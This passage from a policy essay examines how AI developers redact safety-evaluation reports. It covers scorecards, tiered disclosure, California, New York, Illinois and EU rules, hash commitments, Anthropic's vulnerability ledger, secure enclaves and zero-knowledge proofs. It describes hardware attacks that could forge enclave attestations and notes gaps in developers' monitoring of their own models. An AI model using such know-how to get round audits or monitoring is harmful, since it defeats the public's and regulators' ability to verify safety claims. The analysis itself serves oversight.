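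In this index, a company earns credit for outside evaluations mainly when it discloses who carried them out. A separate indicator covers whether a third party has direct access to the training data. As worded, it appears to give a developer credit for letting an outsider see material that the public can't, which departs slightly from the strict view.

Stelling and colleagues used the narrowest evidence base, scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from the published frameworks alone. A company gets 0% on any criterion its framework doesn't mention, even if it covers the topic in a confidential document, a survey answer or a published model report. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the graders would not credit it unless the current framework included it, because the practice might have ended.

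A framework can still earn credit for outside reviews if it commits the company to them. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues give full marks to a company that promises either to run rigorous evaluations itself or to seek them from third parties. They credit the promise and do not assess the reviewers' quality. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

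Stelling and colleagues come closest to arguing that only publicly checkable evidence should earn credit. They say they based their criteria on practices that companies should document publicly, and that a low score probably means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. But they are assessing policies, which have little need to include dangerous information. They also accept that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents could score below a weaker company that writes more. Meta scored 21% in their results and Google DeepMind 20%. On the website AI Lab Watch, which uses a broader range of evidence, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

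### What readers can infer from silence

Scoring a withheld detail as absent amounts to assuming the worst about it. Economists have worked out when that assumption is reasonable.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know this, and sellers can stay silent but can't get away with lying. Suppose the same is true of AI developers, and the quality of their safety testing is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone stays silent, readers can only assume the average, 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 does better by publishing. Once they do, the silent ones average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes as well. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain from publishing, and readers are right to treat silence as a zero.

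Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this breaks down when disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs every developer 0.2, perhaps because it helps competitors. There will be some threshold, *t*, below which developers stay silent. Their average quality is *t*/2, so readers value silence at that amount. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.4.

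Developers of quality below 0.4 stay silent, and readers rate them at 0.2. Publishing takes 0.2 off what a developer gains, so a developer of quality 0.5 publishes and is left with 0.3, which is better than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A developer of quality 0.3 would be left with only 0.1, so it doesn't publish. Silence is still a sign of lower quality, but a reader who scores it as zero underrates silent developers on average, and greatly underrates those just below 0.4.

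In practice, the security harm from publishing also differs between developers. One company may have tested its model with a working pathogen protocol, and another with general biology questions that would be harmless to publish. Suppose half of the developers lose nothing by publishing, the other half lose 0.4, and readers can't tell which is which. The average loss is still 0.2. If readers assign silent developers a quality of *s*, the first half publish when their quality is above *s* and the second half when it is above *s* + 0.4. Readers' estimate matches the actual average quality of the silent developers when *s* is about 0.28. Some developers with a quality as high as 0.68 now stay silent, whereas previously none above 0.4 did.

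Giving credit only for publicly checkable evidence could also favor less responsible developers. Thorough testing for biological weapons risk probably produces more dangerous material than superficial testing, so the better developers may have more to withhold. Because much of the harm from publishing a dangerous protocol falls on other people, a careless company might ignore that harm, publish everything and score well, while a responsible one withheld the details and scored badly.

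The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what an attestation might be worth. Suppose a trustworthy reviewer tells readers which developers face the high security cost. Readers can then value silence from the others at zero. Among the high-cost developers, everyone below 0.8 stays silent, and readers value their silence at 0.4. Without the attestation they would value it at 0.28, so an honest developer gains from having its reasons confirmed. The value is still below the overall average of 0.5 because the best high-cost developers publish anyway.

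This reasoning depends on readers noticing when a developer says nothing and on developers being unable to bluff, and neither is certain with AI safety reports. A developer with poor tests can publish a vague reassurance instead, and readers who can't check it may take it for good news. Supporters of the strict view can fairly reply that a scorecard should reward only claims that outsiders can test.

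### Dangerous details and unmarked gaps

The obvious objection is that some details are dangerous to publish. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators is whether a developer discloses the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its risk evaluations. This is sensible for most tests, but one of OpenAI's virology tests for GPT-5.5 consists of 350 questions that SecureBio keeps private. Publishing them would spoil the test and might help somebody troubleshoot work on a virus.

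A defender of the strict rule can answer that a low score doesn't oblige a company to publish, since it can accept the lost points and explain why. This is logically sound but somewhat understates the pressure to publish. People who make scorecards generally hope that companies will respond to them, and the new disclosures of 2024 suggest that companies do. If companies will reveal their training compute to improve their scores, one could also reveal a security-sensitive protocol for the same reason.

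Another answer is to leave dangerous details out of the calculation. The hypothetical developer with 11 points out of 20 would then be scored on the remaining 17 criteria and get 65%. It would gain 10 percentage points by claiming a security reason, without any outsider checking the claim. If the strict rule is meant to stop companies from benefiting from secrecy, this version is worse than STREAM's.

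It would be better to apply the strict rule only to details that would do little harm if published, and many missing details are of this kind. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as how the tester prompted the model and how much randomness it allowed in the answers (the temperature). Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, the third parties had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Publishing a temperature setting seems unlikely to help anyone plan an attack. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning more or less holds for such details, and a zero for leaving them out seems fair.

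The strict rule also gives developers a reason to hide their redactions. A marked redaction and an unmarked omission both earn no credit, but the marked one invites questions from journalists and critics. A company that cares about its reputation would do better to delete the passage and leave no sign of it, so readers wouldn't know to discount for the omission.

Checklists help to some extent. A grader who looks for the same items in every report will notice a missing one whether or not the developer marked the omission, as the row of nine "Not Mentioned" entries shows. An unmarked omission then earns no more credit than a marked one. But this works only for items that somebody thought to list. Few checklists would include the monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic admitted in August 2026, for example, and if the company had left out the whole passage, a grader probably would not have noticed.

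Scorecards could give a small amount of credit for each redaction that is clearly marked and explained. At a quarter of a point each, three such redactions would raise the hypothetical developer's score from 55% to about 59%. Publishing the same details would still earn four times as much, so the developer would have little reason to redact more than it needed to. Scorecards could also list marked redactions separately from missing information, so that readers could see which gaps the developer had admitted. Neither change would reveal omissions that the developer left unmarked and no grader thought to look for, because finding those requires somebody to compare the public report with the full one.

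## The view that withheld details belong with governments and vetted recipients

Under tiered disclosure, developers choose the audience for each detail according to the harm it could do. The public gets whatever is safe to publish, a small group of vetted recipients gets more, and the most dangerous details go only to people who need them, for example to fix a vulnerability. Much of the appeal is that a government office could compare the public report with the full one, which would stay unpublished.

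### Matching the audience to the hazard

Some details are too dangerous to publish but fairly safe to share with a few specialists, who are also the people most likely to find a mistake in them. Suppose again that a specialist has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a hidden test. If three specialists work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 94%, compared with the 79% for 30 typical readers of a published version. If each specialist has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is only about 3%.

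The trade-off gets worse as the group grows. With 50 recipients, the chance of a leak rises to 39%, while the chance of finding the flaw can increase only slightly. The 94% figure is optimistic if the three specialists trained in the same laboratory or the developer picked all of them, because they may then miss the same things.

Vetted recipients can lose material unintentionally, and each one is another target for attackers. METR, which handles confidential information from developers, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

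The AAIMES Network suggests three audiences for an evaluator's findings: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers who have to fix the problems. It would share dangerous test questions only with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for them. By default, it would publish as much as possible, and it asks evaluators to think carefully about what they withhold.

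### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

The most detailed scheme of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). It restricts information by default and shares it with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so is harmless. The Forum drew the scheme from expert discussions and describes it as preliminary thinking across its member companies, so it shows what developers were prepared to disclose.

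The scheme sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers:

- **Public.** This tier has the research question, the scientific domain, the broad methods, the background of any human participants, the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators should report the methods and results of public benchmarks in full. For any benchmark they should publish one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.
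- **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators can also see complete threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results and "model enhancements", the Forum's term for elicitation techniques.
- **Private.** Specific vulnerabilities, the training data used to improve a model on a biology benchmark, and private datasets stay with the developer and the few others who need them for a decision, such as an evaluator or a national security agency.

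Even the public tier calls for more than the leading developers were publishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, but Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found no adequate example question in any of the three companies' model reports from that spring.

Many of the Frontier Model Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there wasn't enough consensus to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. The example in the STREAM standard treats jailbreaks in much the same way.

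### When the audience depends on the result

Eight of the 18 items can move to another tier depending on what the evaluation finds. Four are in the public tier: the models tested, the sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. Three are in the middle tier: the threat models, the interpretation of results and the model enhancements. The eighth, the specific vulnerabilities, is in the private tier.

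The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators normally name the model they tested, but withhold the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. It also recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix it. These recommendations conflict when a publicly available model has such a weakness.

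Details of a vulnerability can also go to a wider audience once the developer has patched it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. Setting an expiry date like this is a good idea, but most redactions have none. There is less reason to hide a jailbreak once it stops working, and publishing it then would let outsiders check whether the developer had described it fairly.

If a developer decides whether to withhold details based on a test's result, withholding them reveals something about that result. Suppose that 10 results in 100 are dangerous. A developer withholds the details of 9 of the 10, and also withholds 9 of the 90 harmless results for commercial reasons. Half of the withheld results are then dangerous, compared with a tenth of all results, so an attacker can focus on the withheld ones. The developer could avoid this by deciding what to publish before running the test, but it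 would then have to withhold many harmless details too.

Some of the Forum's experts argue for more transparency in every respect when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall risk level. It seems right that the imaginary developer with 48 questions would disclose more if its result were a reassuring 52% than if it were an alarming 85%.

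The scheme has two large gaps. It has no procedure for deciding who counts as trusted, although its list of recipients includes rival developers and vendors with commercial interests. It also has no provision for recipients to tell the public anything. A developer could follow the tiers perfectly and have six agencies read its full threat model, and an ordinary reader would be no better informed about whether the threat model made sense.

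METR took up the same problem three months later in "What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?", which it describes as its current views on the information relevant to "visibility into frontier AI risk". The Forum starts with the harm a disclosure might do, while METR starts with what outsiders need in order to see the risk. The difference matters most for details that are both hazardous and important, such as a gap in a company's monitoring of its own models. Someone thinking only about hazard would classify the gap as a specific vulnerability and ask nothing more, but someone thinking about visibility would still want to know who outside the company will judge how bad it is.

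### California: the developer keeps the original

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns part of this view into law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

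A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The duty to describe redactions improves on voluntary practice, because a developer that cuts a passage from a legally required document can't do so silently. But the law lets developers withhold trade secrets on the same terms as details that affect public safety, without even the balancing test that Anthropic applies to its own business secrets.

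A bigger weakness is that the law requires only summaries. A developer can leave an embarrassing test out of a summary without redacting anything, so the duty to explain redactions never applies. Developers who write long, candid reports will have redactions to justify, while a developer who writes two vague pages may have none.

SB 53 also doesn't require companies to give the unredacted original to a regulator. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months, but these are only summaries. The Attorney General could presumably demand a retained original during an investigation, but the redacted report may not contain the information that would prompt one.

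The California Legislature barred developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures to the Attorney General by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees, who are among the few people who know the withheld details, can report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. The protection covers employees, so an outside reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement can't rely on it.

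The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

California lawmakers had considered going further. The 2024 bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. An earlier draft of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030, with the auditor sending a summary to the Attorney General. SB 53 as enacted contains neither provision.

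### The EU: the regulator gets the original

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, puts the regulator in a much stronger position. Developers who sign its safety chapter send their risk framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also send a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. Both documents are unredacted, except that the model report leaves out anything national security law forbids the developer to include.

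That report has to explain how the developer assessed the risk and why it considers the risk acceptable. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more samples. For the 48-question test, officials would see some of the questions and the model's answers, and could judge for themselves whether the questions had much to do with weapons.

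The public is entitled to far less. Signatories publish a summarised version of each document, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards, but the Code doesn't require a reason for each removal. Californian readers may therefore get a better account of what is missing than European readers do, although European officials receive the missing text itself.

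Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

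### New York and Illinois

New York started closer to the European approach and ended up close to California's. As first passed, its act required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would also have required an independent audit every year. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that brought the law more into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out that the final version requires no third-party audit. The final version also drops the duty to make unredacted protocols available to state officials.

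The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's grounds for redaction, duty to describe and justify redactions, and five-year retention period almost word for word. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

However, New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The act explicitly allows the office to consider requiring developers to send it their risk frameworks. Such a rule could restore some of the access that legislators removed, although the act doesn't specify whether the frameworks would have to be unredacted.

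Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Its law, SB 315, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026. Large developers must be audited every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

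The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations, the methodology, the nature of the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though that rule might not be enough to make a paid auditor independent.

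This is the closest these laws come to third-party attestation. It resembles ISO attestation in that the auditor checks the developer against stated requirements. But a developer can comply with its own framework and still draw the wrong conclusion from a badly designed test, and a compliance audit might not catch the error.

The developer under audit can also redact parts of the auditor's report before publishing it. It must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists the grounds for redaction as trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security.

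Law firms disagree about what the state receives. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe a duty to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and McDermott shares this reading. If it is right, Illinois officials do not routinely see more of the audit than the public does. Crowell & Moring instead describe a duty to provide the report on request.

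| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may redact | The developer | The developer, in the public version | The developer | The developer, in the auditor's report |
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Same as California | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security |
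| Who sees the original | No outsider by default; the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office | No outsider by default; the developer keeps it for five years | The auditor; the developer keeps it while the model is deployed, plus five years |
| What the public is told | A framework and summaries, with the nature of and reason for each redaction | A summarised version, where necessary for systemic risk | Same as California | A high-level summary and the redacted audit report |
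| Penalty for a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for misleading answers to the Commission | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Penalties under the act; the lead auditor also certifies the results |

### The first year

Most of these powers had not yet taken effect in December 2026. California's law had applied since January, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. New York's act was due to take effect in January 2027, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois were more than a year away.

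Redacted documents did appear during the year, including Anthropic's risk reports of February and August. California's rules may not govern them. Those rules cover redactions in documents a developer publishes to comply with the act, and a full risk report goes well beyond the summaries the act requires. A developer could reasonably argue that its redacted appendix is voluntary and needs no statutory justification.

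The public also might not find out whether a regulator had asked for an unredacted original or read it. Neither the three state laws nor the Code requires a regulator to announce such a request. California exempts the confidential summaries and incident reports from its public records law. The annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 covers safety incidents in anonymised form and has no section for redactions.

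Voluntary review gave the public more to read. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026, before any American state had required an audit.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which falls short of appointing an auditor. For withheld details, the accord's value will depend on whether the auditors can read the unredacted reports and publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

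### Regulators who read and say nothing

Under tiered disclosure, someone competent may have checked the withheld evidence, but unless that person reports back, ordinary readers have to guess what happened. The regulator may have been satisfied, may not have read the evidence, or may be arguing with the company in private.

Suppose one report in five contains a material flaw. The regulator reads half of all reports, spots the flaw in 60% of the flawed ones it reads, and takes public action on half of those. It then stays silent on 85% of flawed reports, so a reader who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 17.5%. If the regulator states that it has read the report in full and found no material flaw, the chance falls to about 9%. The public therefore learns much more from a one-sentence statement than from silence, even though the regulator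 is equally skilled in both cases.

People who favour regulators can reply that enforcement matters more than informing readers. A company can ignore a reviewer who reports a serious problem, but a regulator can demand more documents, order changes or impose a fine. Volkswagen, for example, confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its cars. A developer that expects an official to read the original will also be more careful about what it claims.

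This reply is strong where regulators have strong powers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's officials would also have to discover the false statement without routinely seeing the original report. If they had a 10% chance of doing so, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per violation, which is unlikely to change how such a company writes a risk report. Bad publicity might worry the company more, but someone would have to reveal the false statement publicly.

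Regulators with strong powers can also fail to act. Bank supervisors can read almost anything in a bank's files, and they keep most of their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, as the Federal Reserve disclosed in a review the following month. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but didn't use their authority to force changes in time. Depositors and investors, who might have put pressure on the bank, didn't know the warnings existed. Publishing them could have started a run on the bank sooner, which is the usual reason for the secrecy.

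The Federal Reserve has also shown that a regulator can report on confidential material without releasing it. In May 2009 it published the results of stress tests on 19 large American banks, after examining confidential data on their loans. It named the ten that needed more capital, about $75 billion in all, and gave the amount for each one, which investors could use without seeing the loan data.

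An AI regulator could do something similar in one page. It could list the reports it had read in full and state whether the developer had described its redactions accurately and whether the withheld evidence supported the published conclusion. This would not require revealing a pathogen or a jailbreak. The AI Office already receives the documents it would need.

New York's statute has the clearest opening for a government office to report on redactions it has checked. From January 2028, the state's new office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes anonymised incidents and any other information it "deems relevant to frontier model safety". The office could use that clause to list the redactions it had checked, but it would first have to use its rulemaking power to obtain the originals. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so the public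 would learn of those checks only if the office or a recipient released it.

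## The view that cryptographic and hardware proofs should replace trusted reviewers

Anyone with a laptop can check some claims about hidden material without taking the word of a reviewer, a regulator or the developer. For example, a developer can prove that it hasn't altered a document since a certain date, or that a particular model got a particular score on a test, while keeping the document, the model and the test secret. This is appealing when the alternative is an official who says nothing or a reviewer the developer picked.

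Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues made an early version of this case in 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to make claims that outsiders could verify, and proposed secure hardware, among other measures. *Attestable Audits* (2025) argued that trusted hardware allows rigorous audits "without compromising sensitive data or proprietary models".

The people who build these tools mostly expect auditors to use them, and don't usually argue that proofs should replace reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, the highest of which could let an auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible" and call for research to make them so.

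### Hash commitments

The simplest method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. A developer could use it for a redacted appendix as follows:

1. It runs the full text of the appendix through the hash function.
2. It publishes the hash in the public report, next to the redaction.
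3. When the secret is no longer dangerous, it releases the full text. Anyone can hash that text and compare the result with the published hash.

If the hash of the released text matches the hash the developer published earlier, the developer had exactly this text when it published the hash. Before the release, nobody can work out the text from the hash. The developer also cannot prepare two versions with the same hash and decide later which to release. With the 224-bit form of SHA-3, a standard hash function, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² (5 × 10³³) attempts.

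However, readers can guess hashed text when there are few possibilities. Suppose the developer hashes the sentence "The model answered 25 of 48 questions correctly." There are only 49 possible scores, so a reader can hash all 49 versions of the sentence and find the match in well under a second. A blacked-out pathogen name has the same problem because the list of plausible pathogens is short.

To keep a reader from guessing the score and checking the guess against the hash, the developer can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and release the value along with the text. With 256 random bits, the reader would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each possible score, which is infeasible.

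Hashing a 200-page report takes a fraction of a second. A developer could hash each redacted passage separately, with its own random value, and later release one passage without exposing the others. This would complement California's requirement that developers keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require a hash, so an official who asked for the original in the fourth year would have no easy way to tell whether someone had edited it.

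### Anthropic's hashes of undisclosed software flaws

Anthropic has used hash commitments for evidence about a dangerous capability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues concede that withholding the details "makes some of our claims difficult to verify".

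Carlini and colleagues therefore published SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents. Some are reports on flaws, and others are working demonstrations of attacks, including two on web browsers and one that bypasses a smartphone's lock screen. The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August.

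In July, the copy of the post on Anthropic's main website still listed all 15 documents only as hashes, so nobody could have matched any hash to its document. Most of the deadlines had probably not passed. But Anthropic had not released the document about a flaw in a cryptography library, even though that flaw had become public on the morning of the post.

Anthropic has revealed details of other flaws through a separate public ledger, which it launched in May. According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. When a flaw's confidentiality period ends, Anthropic publishes a page about it with the text it hashed. A reader can download this text, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

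To fulfil an April commitment, Anthropic has to publish the exact file it hashed in April. A match in the ledger doesn't fulfil the commitment, even if both concern the same flaw. The ledger uses a longer form of SHA-3 and hashes a standardised record of each finding, so the two hashes would differ.

Anthropic's list of what goes into each record doesn't mention a random value. Leaving it out is probably safe here, because each record includes a technical description and steps for reproducing the flaw, which nobody is likely to guess word for word. If a company used the same format for test scores, outsiders could work out the scores by trying possible values.

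#### Dates, withdrawals and false reports

A commitment is only as good as the evidence for its date. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each hash, but Anthropic says this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptic therefore needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time. Coopersmith's message to a public security mailing list on 23 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), is good independent evidence that the dashboard existed by then, but proving anything about a particular flaw would require a saved copy of its hash.

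Carlini and colleagues described a FreeBSD flaw in full in April. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, couldn't find it in the ledger in June, but it was there in November. Anthropic may have listed the flaw's hash earlier without revealing what it was. If Anthropic added the hash after April, the hash is not evidence that it knew about the flaw beforehand, because the flaw was already public.

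A developer can also abandon a commitment. About five months after the April post, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, recounted the ledger's entries for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of 2,736 entries, Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and withdrawn 245. Many withdrawals may only be corrections, since changing a detail in a record produces a new hash and a new entry. But an entry withdrawn before Anthropic reveals the flaw shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic withdrew it to correct a typo or because the flaw was a false alarm.

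A company with 20 test results could hash all of them and reveal only the best one. Anthropic's rule that it never removes a hash from the ledger is a sensible protection, because readers can at least count the hashes whose results it never revealed.

A match also does not show that the document is true. Anthropic admits in a footnote that the files behind its April hashes "could be empty". The ledger depends on people to establish that the flaws are real. Six outside security firms reproduce many of them before Anthropic reports them, and Anthropic says this human work is the step that limits the pace. Software maintainers then judge the flaws themselves. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% "critical" or "high", while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

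Garrity also found that the dashboard's totals didn't match the ledger. For instance, the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. He found these problems by counting entries and comparing them with other public records, and neither of his articles mentions recomputing a hash.

Hash commitments suit software flaws unusually well because the details become much less dangerous once users have installed a patch, and Anthropic can then publish them. A protocol for growing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, and until then the public could not check it against its hash. The developer could still reveal the protocol to a regulator, who could check the hash, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

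### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. It lets two parties run a test together when neither wants to show the other its secrets. For example, a government institute could use one to test a developer's secret model on 48 secret biology questions.

1. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, mark the answers and output only the score. Both can read the program's code.
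2. They load the program into an enclave. The chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the agreed program.
4. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the institute does the same with its questions. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test. The enclave signs the score together with hashes of the model and the questions, then deletes both.

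Anyone can check the final signature using the manufacturer's public records. The institute never gets the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a later model on them.

Engineers call the chip's signature "remote attestation". The term can confuse readers of safety reports, because the signature only identifies the program the chip is running, whereas a reviewer gives an opinion of the withheld material.

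The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran benchmarks this way on Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from Meta. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The trial showed that the procedure works, but neither side had much to lose if the protection failed. A company would presumably want more evidence before putting its best model in an enclave alongside someone else's code.

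Protected hardware slows tests only slightly, so running time is not the main obstacle. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that switching on the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. For larger models and longer texts, the slowdown was close to zero. A test that normally takes ten hours would therefore take less than 11. The set-up is more complicated for the largest models, which run on many chips at once, because the protection must also cover the connections between chips.

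The bigger problem is that researchers have repeatedly broken the kind of hardware these proofs rely on. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges "a dependency on trusted hardware providers". In 2024, researchers published an attack called BadRAM, which used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size and defeated the protection on AMD's server chips. AMD issued a fix. In 2025, another group published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel machines. Someone with such a key could forge the chip's signature and certify a test that never took place.

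Both attacks require physical access to the machine. This is reassuring for a bank worried about remote hackers, but the suspect in an AI safety test may be the developer, who often controls the computers. The test should therefore run in a building that the developer can't enter. A large cloud company could provide one, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested heavily in AI developers. A government data centre might be better, if the developer would agree to it.

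### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own computers and produces a file that proves it did the computation correctly. The file reveals nothing about the model's weights beyond what follows from the result, and readers don't have to trust a chip.

The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, much like a salted hash. Software then translates every multiplication and addition in the test into a statement about two polynomials, which are identical if and only if the developer did every step correctly.

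Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. A checker who picks one point at random from *N* possibilities will therefore miss a false computation with probability at most *d*/*N*. If *d* is a billion and *N* is 2¹²⁸, this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The checker needs only a few values and doesn't have to repeat the computation. The developer must commit to the polynomials before it learns the checker's point, and it disguises them with random numbers so the values don't reveal the weights.

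Tobin South and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to model testing in their 2024 paper, *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. Their method lets a developer prove that a model achieved a stated score on public questions while keeping its weights private. In a biological weapons test, the questions are usually secret too. The developer could commit to those questions and prove the model's score on them, but readers would still not have seen the questions.

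Cryptographic proofs slow a model down much more than an enclave does. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. A run like that normally takes about a second or less, so proving it took roughly a thousand times as long.

At 15 minutes a question, a 48-question multiple-choice test would take 12 hours, which is tolerable. But if the time rises in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per question and 38 days for the test. A developer could divide the work among many chips, but would struggle more with tests in which the model works for hours with software tools, because these require far more computation and the proof would also have to cover what the tools did.

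These proofs also usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so the developer has to show that the approximate model behaves like the one it sells, perhaps by comparing the two models' scores on public questions.

### What a proven score of 52% leaves open

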